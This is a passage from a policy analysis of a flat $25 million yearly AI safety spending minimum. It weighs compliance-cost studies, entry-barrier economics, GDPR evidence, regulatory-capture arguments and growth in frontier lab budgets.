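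Even so, the estimate shows that a cost can be very uneven and still be affordable. The small developer could do everything in the memo for one model for around 2 percent of its annual budget. A $25 million minimum would crush it mainly because $25 million is far more than those tasks cost. A flat minimum of $1 million would be just as uneven, with the small developer's burden still 400 times the large one's, but it would force few small developers to close.

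### One start-up's costs

Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* is much more pessimistic. It combines a general simulation with the experience of PerceptIn, a California start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles.

In the simulation, a company's gross profit and ordinary expenses are set percentages of its revenue. Compliance costs it 5 percent of revenue plus a fixed sum. When the fixed sum triples, the start-up's operating margin, its profit as a share of revenue, falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while a technology giant's margin hardly changes.

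Tripling the fixed sum lowers the start-up's profit margin by 20 percentage points, so the sum must originally have been 10 percent of its revenue. This is the same F/B arithmetic as before, with revenue in place of the development budget. The example shows how quickly a fixed cost can turn a profit into a loss, but it is not evidence that actual AI start-ups spend 10 percent of their revenue this way.

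The figures for PerceptIn come from people with first-hand knowledge of the company. Compliance cost the company an average of $344,000 per deployment, 2.3 times the roughly $150,000 it spent on research and development. In China, where regulators had no detailed testing standards, the company spent $25,000 a month simulating traffic situations to win approval. In Japan it spent $500,000 over two years, much of it on a publicity campaign to gain the government's confidence.

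These numbers are weak evidence about language models, because PerceptIn needed permission to run vehicles among pedestrians in several countries and raised its total by counting marketing as compliance. Its experience in one European city is more useful. The company budgeted 20 person-days and $10,000 for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios, but spent 400 person-days and $200,000. A large company can absorb a bill twenty times the estimate on a small project more easily than a start-up can. A flat spending minimum has an advantage over a set task here, because the developer knows the amount before the year begins.

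### Compliance costs across American firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how compliance costs vary with size, using a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They used keywords, language-processing software and manual sorting to judge how closely each of 19,636 job tasks related to regulation, based on its description. They then estimated how much of each occupation's work was compliance, and combined these estimates with each firm's spending on each occupation to calculate the share of its wage bill that went to compliance.

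The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under a narrow definition, and 3.33 percent under a broad one that includes tax work. The researchers checked their measure in industries where the rules had changed. It rose among credit card issuers after Congress restricted card fees in 2009, and fell in oil and gas extraction after Congress loosened environmental rules in 2005.

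The burden rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. Firms of around that size spent a share of wages that was about 47 percent greater than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent greater than the largest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar curve in 14 million job advertisements, where medium-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

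They attribute the rising part of the curve to lighter rules for small businesses, which legislators often exempt. They found no evidence that weaker enforcement against small firms mattered much. Fixed costs help explain the falling part. A large firm can afford compliance specialists, who do the work more efficiently. Their share of compliance spending almost triples between firms of 50 people and firms of 5,000.

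Small American firms have the lightest measured compliance burden, which weakens this evidence as support for the fixed minimum's critics. But that burden is light largely because of exemptions, and a fixed minimum offers none to the developers it covers. Among larger firms, the relative burden falls surprisingly little with size, and the largest firms' burden is only about 15 percent lower than that of firms with 500 employees. If compliance cost every firm the same sum, a firm with 5,000 employees would have a tenth of the relative burden of a firm with 500 at similar wages. Most compliance work in the United States evidently grows nearly in proportion to firm size, so the burden of a flat $25 million would be far more uneven than that of ordinary regulation.

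The burden on the smallest firms may be heavier than the data show. Trebbi and colleagues did not count outside lawyers and consultants, who account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. A start-up association told Renda and colleagues that small firms rely more on outside lawyers because they have few of their own. The Trebbi measure also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules, and it can't include firms that never opened because of the rules.

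### Whether equal danger justifies an equal amount

Supporters of a fixed minimum can reply that the developer's burden is the wrong concern. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the harm to the victims is the same whatever the size of the company that built it. An airline that can't afford to maintain its aircraft shouldn't fly them, and likewise a developer that can't afford to make a dangerous model safe shouldn't build it. If the necessary work costs $25 million, the small developer has to spend that much to build the model, even though it is half its budget.

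This argument holds only if the small developer's model is as dangerous as the large one's, which is possible. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes a continuing debate about whether rules based on training compute overlook smaller, specialised models that may carry similar risks. A model trained on biological data might be an example. But a developer with $50 million might equally be building a translation model, and a flat minimum would require it to spend the same $25 million. The argument can justify the same minimum for both developers only if the law limits coverage to models that are about equally dangerous.

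Equal protection can cost different developers different amounts. Testing two models for the same biological knowledge should cost about the same, because the testers ask the same questions and need the same expertise. Guarding two sets of model files against the same thieves might also cost similar amounts, although the larger company has more staff and buildings through which a thief could get in. But a developer whose model handles a thousand times as many requests needs roughly a thousand times as much compute for monitoring.

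Whether a larger developer poses more risk also depends on how its model might cause harm. If the main danger is that customers misuse the model on the developer's own service, a developer with more customers poses more risk than a smaller one with an identical model. If the developer publishes the model files or someone steals them, anyone with suitable chips can run the model, and the developer's size hardly matters. The case for equal duties is therefore stronger for file security and pre-release testing than for monitoring.

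In each case the argument supports an equal standard of safety, which is closer to an outcome requirement or a set task than to a spending minimum. With the illustrative costs above, the small developer can do the necessary work for $6 million. Making it spend another $19 million doesn't make potential victims any safer unless the $6 million estimate is too low. It might be, since nobody knows how much safety work is enough, and a cautious legislator could reasonably ask for a margin. But the same uncertainty applies to the large developer, which could meet the minimum by spending a small fraction of the $405 million it needs.

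### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

Some of the fixed costs may not last. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI that AI systems will increasingly do compliance work, including running safety tests, searching models for weaknesses, strengthening computer security, watching for incidents, following changes in the law, writing the required reports and corresponding with regulators. OpenAI is already investing in using its models to attack its own defences continuously, to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

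O'Keefe and Frazier don't expect automation to eliminate the cost of compliance. A software agent can't physically guard a data centre, some tests need human participants, and automation can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release. The law professor Paul Ohm is more optimistic and thinks automation will bring the cost of most compliance close to zero. Automation can also replace wages with a computing bill. OpenAI's monitoring is already largely automatic, but it still uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors.

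If automation mainly reduces fixed costs, it would help small developers most. Suppose it cuts the $5 million fixed cost in the earlier illustration to $1 million and leaves the variable cost at 2 percent. The small developer's bill falls from $6 million to $2 million, or from 12 percent of its budget to 4 percent. The large developer's bill falls from $405 million to $401 million, a reduction of about 1 percent.

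Marino and Lane also favour automated compliance, but they note that software that checks whether an AI system complies with the law needs complete and current information about the system, including data and models from outside suppliers. No one has yet solved the problem of verifying that information without direct access to it. If small developers buy in more of their components than large ones do, they may run into this problem more often.

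O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when software can do most of the work of complying. Their sample law restricts the export of models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would come into force a month after the government finds a tool that identifies such models with error rates of at most 1 percent, is available to every covered firm, and costs no more than $10,000 per model. Unlike a compute threshold, which exempts small firms, this kind of trigger limits the cost for every firm the law covers. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does.

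Automation would not reduce the burden of the $25 million minimum. If safety tests become ten times cheaper, a developer that must spend $25 million has to buy ten times as many, or find something else that qualifies, and the small developer still gives up half its budget. A minimum of fifty safety researchers would be worse, because the developer would have to keep paying fifty people even if AI could do most of their work. Automation lowers the cost of meeting a minimum only if the minimum requires a specific task, rather than a set amount of spending or staff.

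## When a fixed minimum keeps new developers out

The founders of a new AI developer would know that it had to spend $25 million a year on safety, even if it had no customers. They wouldn't start the company unless they expected it to earn enough to cover that spending on top of its other costs.

An entry barrier is a cost or rule that keeps new firms out of a market. Economists have argued for decades about what counts as one, and a fixed minimum meets one of the two main definitions but not the other.

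### Two definitions of an entry barrier

The economist Joe Bain defined barriers to entry by their effect on prices. An industry has barriers to the extent that established firms can persistently keep prices above the lowest possible average cost without attracting new competitors. Anything that allows this can be a barrier, including the need to operate on a large scale. George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer has to bear and the firms already in the industry do not.

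The $25 million minimum would not be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, because every covered developer pays it. It would be one if the law exempted companies founded before a certain date. Under Bain's definition, the minimum would be a barrier if it left so few developers that prices stayed high.

*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) applies both definitions to a market where firms must pay a fixed cost they can't recover by leaving. A newcomer enters if it expects to earn more than its own fixed cost once it is competing, regardless of what the incumbent paid years ago. A monopolist can therefore be completely safe from competition even though newcomers face exactly the cost it once faced. There is still no barrier under Stigler's definition. Schmalensee prefers Bain's definition for American antitrust law, which is mainly concerned with whether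 new firms will bring prices down.

Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, criticises both Stigler's and Bain's definitions. He borrows an example from Stigler in which a government limits an industry to 100 firms and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Every firm pays the same price for a licence, so there is no barrier under Stigler's definition, even though a 101st firm can't enter. Carlton also argues that Bain never properly explained how features like large scale lead to high prices, which also depend on how hard the firms compete. Carlton would rather ask how quickly new firms erode high profits. For a safety minimum, the equivalent question is how many developers it keeps out and for how long. A standard model of competition gives a rough estimate of the number.

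### How many developers a market can support

In the Cournot model, named after a nineteenth-century French mathematician, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. Suppose the firms are identical and the price falls in a straight line as total sales Q rise:

price = a − b × Q

Here a is the peak price, at which nobody buys, and b is the slope of demand. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost K every year. A firm selling q units, while its rivals together sell R, earns (a − b(q + R) − c) × q before its fixed cost. That is largest when a − c − bR − 2bq = 0. With n identical firms, R is (n − 1)q, so

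q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

price − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost. If M stands for (a − c)²/b, that profit is M/(n + 1)². New firms keep entering as long as it covers K, so the number the market supports is

n = √(M/K) − 1, rounded down

M measures the size of the market in dollars a year. A monopolist would earn M/4 before its fixed cost. Schmalensee's condition for entry is the same formula with M set to 1.

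A fixed safety minimum raises K by $25 million. The table shows two markets, one where K equals the medium developer's development budget and one where it equals the small developer's.

| | Market with high fixed costs | Market with low fixed costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market size, M | $110 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Fixed cost, K | $1 billion | $50 million |
| √(M/K) − 1 | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| Firms without the minimum | 9 | 9 |
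| Fixed cost with the minimum | $1.025 billion | $75 million |
| √(M/K) − 1 with the minimum | 9.36 | 7.56 |
| Firms with the minimum | 9 | 7 |
| Yearly profit per firm, without and with | $100 million, $75 million | $5 million, $10.9 million |

Both markets start with nine developers because M is 110 times K in each. In the larger market, the ninth developer has $100 million in profit, which is enough to pay for the minimum. In the smaller market, it has $5 million, which is not enough. With the minimum in place, nine developers in the smaller market would each lose $20 million a year and eight would each lose about $7 million, so the market settles at seven.

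Because the number of developers depends on the square root of fixed costs, it falls by a smaller percentage than those costs rise. In the smaller market, the minimum raises fixed costs by 50 percent and removes 22 percent of the developers. Rounding to a whole number of developers also affects the result. If the larger market were worth $102 billion instead of $110 billion, its ninth developer would have only $20 million to spare, and the same minimum would push it out.

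With two fewer developers in the market, buyers pay more. The gap between price and unit cost grows by a quarter, and buyers are worse off by about $122 million a year. Buyers and developers together lose less, about $90 million, which is roughly half of the $175 million that the seven remaining developers now spend on safety. The combined loss is smaller because the two developers that left no longer spend $50 million each on models that mostly took customers from the other seven. Economists call this problem excess entry, and Schmalensee notes that it is common in economic models of this kind, where customers won from rivals are a gain to a new firm but not to society.

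This part of the result depends heavily on the assumption that all developers sell the same thing. If one of the two missing companies would have built something nobody else offered, buyers lose more than the model shows.

The number of firms is also a poor guide to how well a market is working. Drawing on work by the economist John Sutton, Carlton points out that fierce competition leaves room for fewer firms because each earns less. If the developers in the smaller market formed a cartel and split the monopoly profit, the market would support 27 of them without the minimum and 18 with it, at the same price. If developers with identical models instead undercut each other until the price fell to unit cost, only one could survive, with or without the minimum.

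Another problem Sutton's work raises for AI is that firms partly choose their own fixed costs. When a market grows, they may spend more on research to outdo each other, so the number of firms may stay the same. A developer that feels it must match its rivals' training runs may face a fixed cost, K, of billions of dollars. At that scale, the cost of training keeps newcomers out, and another $25 million makes little difference.

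The minimum could matter more where customers are loyal to their current supplier. *Technical Appendix to “What Is a Barrier to Entry?”*, by McAfee, Mialon and Williams, describes a market with one incumbent and one possible entrant. In that market, economies of scale don't delay entry by themselves, but they lengthen the delay that brand loyalty causes. A new developer that needs three years to win customers would have spent $75 million on the minimum by then. It could stop paying by closing, though, and Schmalensee notes that a cost firms can escape by leaving protects incumbents less than one they can't recover.

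### When incumbents gain from a rule they also pay for

The seven survivors in the smaller market each pay $25 million more than before but make about twice the profit. A developer confident that it would survive would have a reason to lobby for the minimum.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argue that a dominant firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs, for example through regulation. Rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the dominant firm can raise its own price at once, even if none of them goes out of business. Cutting prices to drive rivals out takes longer, and the firm loses money in the meantime that it may never earn back. The dominant firm can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that the rule raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than it raises its average cost.

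A large developer with $20 billion of sales would easily meet that condition. The minimum costs it 0.125% of sales, so a price rise slightly above that would leave it better off if its customers kept buying.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price rises because each unit costs rivals more, so they sell less. A fixed minimum doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a rival that can afford it has no reason to sell less or charge more. The minimum helps the large developer only if it drives a rival out, keeps a new one from starting, or takes money that a rival unable to borrow would have spent on a better model. In the $110 billion market, none of the nine developers leaves and each ends up $25 million poorer, so all nine should oppose the rule.

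The argument also requires that the excluded companies were holding prices down. A developer with $50 million a year might do that by selling a cheap model good enough for routine work. But the large developer gains nothing from the smaller one's removal if the smaller one served a niche that the large developer ignores, or if the smaller one's customers switch to a free model from a country where the law doesn't apply.

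### When a standard makes competition stronger

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a related kind of rule. In his model, two firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Higher quality means a higher fixed cost. Without regulation, the firms choose very different qualities, because a cheap basic product and an expensive good one don't compete much for the same buyers. A minimum quality standard forces the basic product closer in quality to the good one, so the firms have to compete harder on price.

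In a simplified example, the most that buyers will pay for each unit of quality is spread evenly from $0 to $1, and serving a buyer costs nothing. One product has 10 units of quality, and the standard raises the other from 2 units to 4.

| | Without the standard | With the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the better product | $4.21 | $3.33 |
| Price of the basic product | $0.42 | $0.67 |
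| Basic product's price per unit of quality | $0.21 | $0.17 |
| Share of people who buy either product | 79 percent | 83 percent |
| Better firm's revenue per 100 people | $222 | $185 |
| Basic firm's revenue per 100 people | $11 | $19 |

Buyers gain because the better product gets cheaper and the basic one improves, and more people buy. In Ronnen's full model, the firm selling the better product responds by improving it somewhat, which softens price competition, but a well-chosen standard still leaves buyers better off and raises total welfare. That firm ends up worse off, so it would have no reason to lobby for the standard.

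The result depends on the basic firm staying in business. Its revenue rises by two thirds in the example, but it must also pay for the extra quality, and a strict enough standard would drive it out and leave a monopoly. The result also depends on firms competing on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard lowers welfare if firms compete on quantity, as they do in the entry model above. Finally, buyers must be able to see quality and care about it.

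A fixed AI safety minimum doesn't fit these assumptions well. It requires spending, which doesn't necessarily make a product better. When the money does reduce the risk of a biological attack, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the model, so customers have little reason to pay for it. Ronnen's argument is more relevant to a rule that requires outcomes on the kinds of safety customers notice, such as how reliably a model follows instructions. Even that rule would have to be affordable, and one that takes half of the small developer's budget is not mild.

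### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Both theories are about what firms could do, and no country has tried a fixed safety minimum for AI. The closest large experiment may be the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It governs how companies handle the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. Much of the work it requires, such as auditing internal systems and appointing a data protection officer, has a large fixed cost. But unlike a safety minimum, GDPR also reduces advertising revenue by limiting what firms can do with data.

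Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps available at the end of 2017, and that number fell by about a third over the next year. Roughly 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The apps that disappeared had few users and together made up about 3 percent of the market.

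Janßen and colleagues found that the entry of new apps fell by 47 percent after the law. They sometimes first noticed an app months after its launch, which could make recent entry look lower than it was, so they compared apps from different quarters at the same age. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40 percent. The law thus seems to have stopped future successes at almost the same rate as new apps overall, whereas it should mostly have stopped failures if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed.

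The researchers estimate that this will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent if developers cannot predict success at all, and by 17.5 percent if they can predict it slightly, as the installation figures suggest. They also consider whether there were too many apps before the law, which the theory of excess entry says is possible. There were too many if consumers valued apps at less than 28 percent of the researchers' dollar estimate, in which the researchers have little confidence.

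The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. About 42 percent of apps made in the EU disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but so did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from six countries far outside it, including India, Japan and Korea. Janßen and colleagues think this shows the law had worldwide effects, but something else could have been affecting apps everywhere. They have some good evidence against that. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't, and entry also halved in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies can't be the whole explanation. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

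Investors closely examine an AI developer that needs $50 million a year before they fund it, so its success may be easier to predict than a phone app's. In that case, a fixed minimum might mostly stop companies that would have failed anyway. But if investors predict success as badly as app developers did, the minimum would also stop some companies that would have become important.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that appeared to be French, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers.

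They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Nine equal firms score 1,111 and seven score 1,429. The index rose from 146 to 171 for all suppliers together, and from 348 to 436 in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely. Of the websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 99 percent kept Google's. Concentration among suppliers other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

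By the end of 2018, the overall concentration index had returned to its starting level, though advertising was still about 6 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures because the industry was also changing for other reasons. Websites may also have stopped worrying about fines, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

These suppliers lost business because their customers left, not because they couldn't afford to comply. The customers may have seen a large supplier as a smaller legal risk or found its product better. A safety law could have the same effect on AI if companies buying AI models assumed that the best-known developers were the safest legally. The entry model doesn't include this effect, which could hurt small developers even if the law's direct cost were low.

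Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used the accounts of about 277,000 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They measured each firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of output from its industry in its country that went to EU consumers. They left EU firms out of the main analysis so that Europe's economic conditions would not distort it. After 2018, profits at the more exposed technology firms were 2.1 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, while sales didn't change. Wage bills and one-off expenses rose. The drop in profits faded after about a year, which is consistent with most of the cost being for setting up new systems. A fixed safety minimum would recur every year, so its effect on profits should last longer.

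Frey and Presidente found mixed evidence on firm size. When they divided firms by sales, small and large firms did about equally badly. When they used number of employees, the estimated loss was around two percentage points greater for small firms. When they used assets, small firms had a clear loss, while the loss for large firms could not be distinguished from zero. They conclude that small firms suffered more, but warn that their data contain too few small firms to test this properly, and they don't insist that the law caused the differences. Tech Monitor reported a much wider gap from their study, with profits down about 12 percent at small IT firms and 4.6 percent at large ones. The published article supports a smaller average loss and a less certain difference by size.

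The three studies fit the theory fairly well on entry but only loosely on concentration. The largest and most lasting effect was that fewer new apps were launched. The shift towards large suppliers was mostly short-lived, and the loss of profit was small. None of the studies separates the law's fixed costs from its limits on using data, so they can't show how much entry a fixed cost alone would prevent.

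### Do AI companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate them, and some critics think they are doing so to raise their rivals' costs. This is usually called regulatory capture, when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

The accusation comes from people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation and thinks President Trump is foolish to say none is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Doescher (2026), writing from the right in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

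A commentary in Fortune makes this argument about state AI laws, claiming that large companies can pay for lawyers and audits in every state, while a three-person team has the same basic duties without those resources. Its main example is PerceptIn, the self-driving start-up, which has since gone out of business, though the article doesn't show that compliance costs caused the closure. It calls for Congress to replace state laws with one national standard. That would spare a start-up from meeting many different sets of rules, but the start-up would still have to pay the fixed cost of complying with the national one.

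Many of these critics have interests of their own. Start-ups and their investors save money if rules are light, just as incumbents may gain if rules are heavy. Either side could still be right, but neither side's description of the burden is neutral.

Anthropic asks for small companies to be exempt. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes a focus on limiting "collateral damage" by exempting companies unlikely to build frontier models. Amodei points to the California and New York laws, whose main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position before the US Senate in 2023, when he proposed licences for the most capable models and said regulation should not slow down small start-ups.

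If the exemption works, the simplest version of the accusation fails, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups with compliance costs would not ask to exempt them. But Frazier, a law scholar who thinks Amodei both is worth listening to and has a large financial stake in the outcome, reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue limits spare them. A bank that buys from both Anthropic and a start-up, for example, might demand the same safety documents from each, whatever the law requires.

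The exemption also does little for companies growing quickly towards the limit, which are the ones a leading developer has most reason to fear. Under the running example's minimum, a company that reaches $500 million in revenue would suddenly have to spend $25 million, or 5 percent of its revenue, while trying to catch up with competitors for whom the same amount is trivial. The exemption's effect therefore depends heavily on where the limit is and what it measures. Critics such as the investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, have objected to particular compute thresholds.

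A company's support for a rule is better evidence of its motives when the rule would cost it something. A $25 million minimum would cost the large developer nothing if it already spends $720 million a year on safety computing. It might support the minimum because it cares about safety or because it wants fewer competitors, and its support alone wouldn't show which. Support for a requirement to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would be harder to explain as an attempt to limit competition, since the large developer would have to give up billions of dollars' worth of other work.

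## How a fixed minimum shrinks as frontier budgets grow

A $25 million minimum requires nothing new of a large developer that already spends $720 million a year on safety computing. A legislator could set the minimum much higher, but budgets would soon outgrow that one too. If a developer's budget multiplies by g each year and the minimum stays at F, the relative burden after t years is

relative burden = F / (B × gᵗ)

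A minimum of $2 billion is 10 percent of the large developer's $20 billion budget, and it falls to 1 percent once the budget has grown tenfold. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 10 / ln g years, which is 3.3 years if the budget doubles every year, 2.1 years if it triples and 1.7 years if it quadruples.

The minimum stops affecting the large developer's spending well before then. The $720 million is 3.6 percent of its budget. If it keeps to that share, its voluntary safety spending will reach the $2 billion minimum after 18 months with the budget doubling every year, or after 11 months with it tripling. The medium developer outgrows the $25 million minimum about as quickly. If it gives safety 1 percent of its budget anyway, it reaches $25 million after 16 months at the doubling rate or ten months at the tripling rate.

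### How fast budgets are growing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so more is now known about its finances. A chart linked from Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, shows that the company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. That is about $19.5 billion a year, almost the same as the large developer's budget in the running example, and 2.8 to 4.8 times Anthropic's 2025 development budget of $4.1 billion to $7 billion. The comparison is rough because the 2025 range comes from press reports and may not follow the same accounting rules. A $25 million minimum would have taken 0.4 to 0.6 percent of the 2025 budget, and would take 0.13 percent now.

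Anthropic's compute bill has grown at a similar rate. It was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, including other infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has tripled each year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

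| | A year earlier | Latest | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $2.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 4.8 times |
| OpenAI, compute spending, 2026 (planned) | $16 billion | $50 billion | 3 times |
| OpenAI, computing power in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | 4 times |

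These figures include compute used to serve customers, which a development budget leaves out. Epoch AI can't measure the same trend for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab, because their parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers, and systems that recommend content and ads.

Growth this fast probably can't last more than a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they have had room to grow faster than the chip industry. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its investment in chips and data centres every year, starting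 from perhaps $1 trillion. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Anthropic's contracts suggest a slower but still steep rise. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized compute spending. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, an average of $105 billion a year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, and Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute from growing. Even if budgets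 grew by only 50 percent a year, a fixed minimum that started at 10 percent of a budget would fall to 1 percent in under six years.

### Dollars, GPU-hours and staff

A minimum set in computing power or staff shrinks as a share of a developer's budget at a different rate from one set in money, because chip prices and researchers' salaries change.

Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the $25 million that buys 10 million GPU-hours today will buy the equivalent of 22 million in three years, and a minimum of 10 million GPU-hours will cost $11.4 million. The cost of a staff minimum is more likely to rise. Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages in 2025. If pay rises by, say, 10 percent a year, fifty researchers who cost $25 million today will cost about $33 million in three years.

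The table shows each minimum after three years if the large developer's budget doubles annually to $160 billion and the small developer's stays at $50 million.

| Minimum | Yearly cost after three years | Share of large developer's budget | Share of small developer's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 million | $25 million | 0.016 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 million GPU-hours | $11.4 million | 0.007 percent | 23 percent |
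| 50 researchers | $33.3 million | 0.021 percent | 67 percent |

All three minimums started at 0.125 percent of the large developer's budget, so even the staff minimum's share has fallen by five sixths. The GPU-hour minimum has shrunk the most, which is a relief for the small developer.

Over shorter periods, compute can also get more expensive. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. A rise of that size, from $2.50 to $3.25 an hour, would cut what $25 million buys from 10 million GPU-hours to 7.7 million. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its filing, says compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A small developer that can't sign a multi-year contract would probably pay the higher price for all its compute,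 so it could pay more than a large developer for the same number of GPU-hours.

The amount of work an H100-equivalent can do can change over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform, which leaves out other ways that chips improve. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this measure with the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agent capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, so an H100-equivalent did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A developer that meets its minimum by having agents search its models for weaknesses now gets more testing from the same number of GPU-hours.

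AI labour makes a staff minimum especially hard to interpret. Buntz quotes Anthropic as saying that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, fifty researchers with enough chips can probably do much more than fifty could in 2023. An Nvidia research executive says his team's compute costs far more than its employees.

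A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how the two inputs combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study how fast AI software improves:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI, and compute means the chips that run experiments. Nobody has shown that safety research follows the same formula, but it also needs both ideas and experiments. If the formula does apply, a developer with $25 million gets the most research by spending 55 percent on labour and 45 percent on compute. If it spends 90 percent on labour instead, it gets about a third less. And if AI makes its researchers four times as productive while its experimental compute stays the same, its output only about doubles. A minimum set in dollars lets the developer change the mix as prices and AI abilities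 change. A minimum set in staff or GPU-hours guarantees only one input, and the developer can still underfund the other.

### When a falling share matters

Whether a shrinking minimum makes anyone less safe depends on what safety work produces.

Some safety spending produces knowledge that anyone can reuse. If a researcher finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying and publishes it, every developer can use the method, and it stays just as useful when one company's budget triples. Ten developers that each spend $25 million a year on this kind of research together fund $250 million of shared work a year. The benefit depends on that total rather than on the share of each developer's budget. This argument holds only if developers publish their findings, as the AI Futures Project's plan would require, and if old discoveries keep working on new models.

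Developers have to repeat other safety work whenever models improve. A model that can operate laboratory equipment needs tests that a simple chatbot doesn't. Monitoring costs also rise as customers use the models more.

Experiments on the largest models also get more expensive. Suppose a useful safety experiment takes 1 percent of the compute that trained a frontier model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the experiment costs about $1.75 million, so $25 million pays for 14 a year. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If it quadruples each year and chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same kind of experiment will cost $16.6 million after two years, and the minimum will pay for only one a year.

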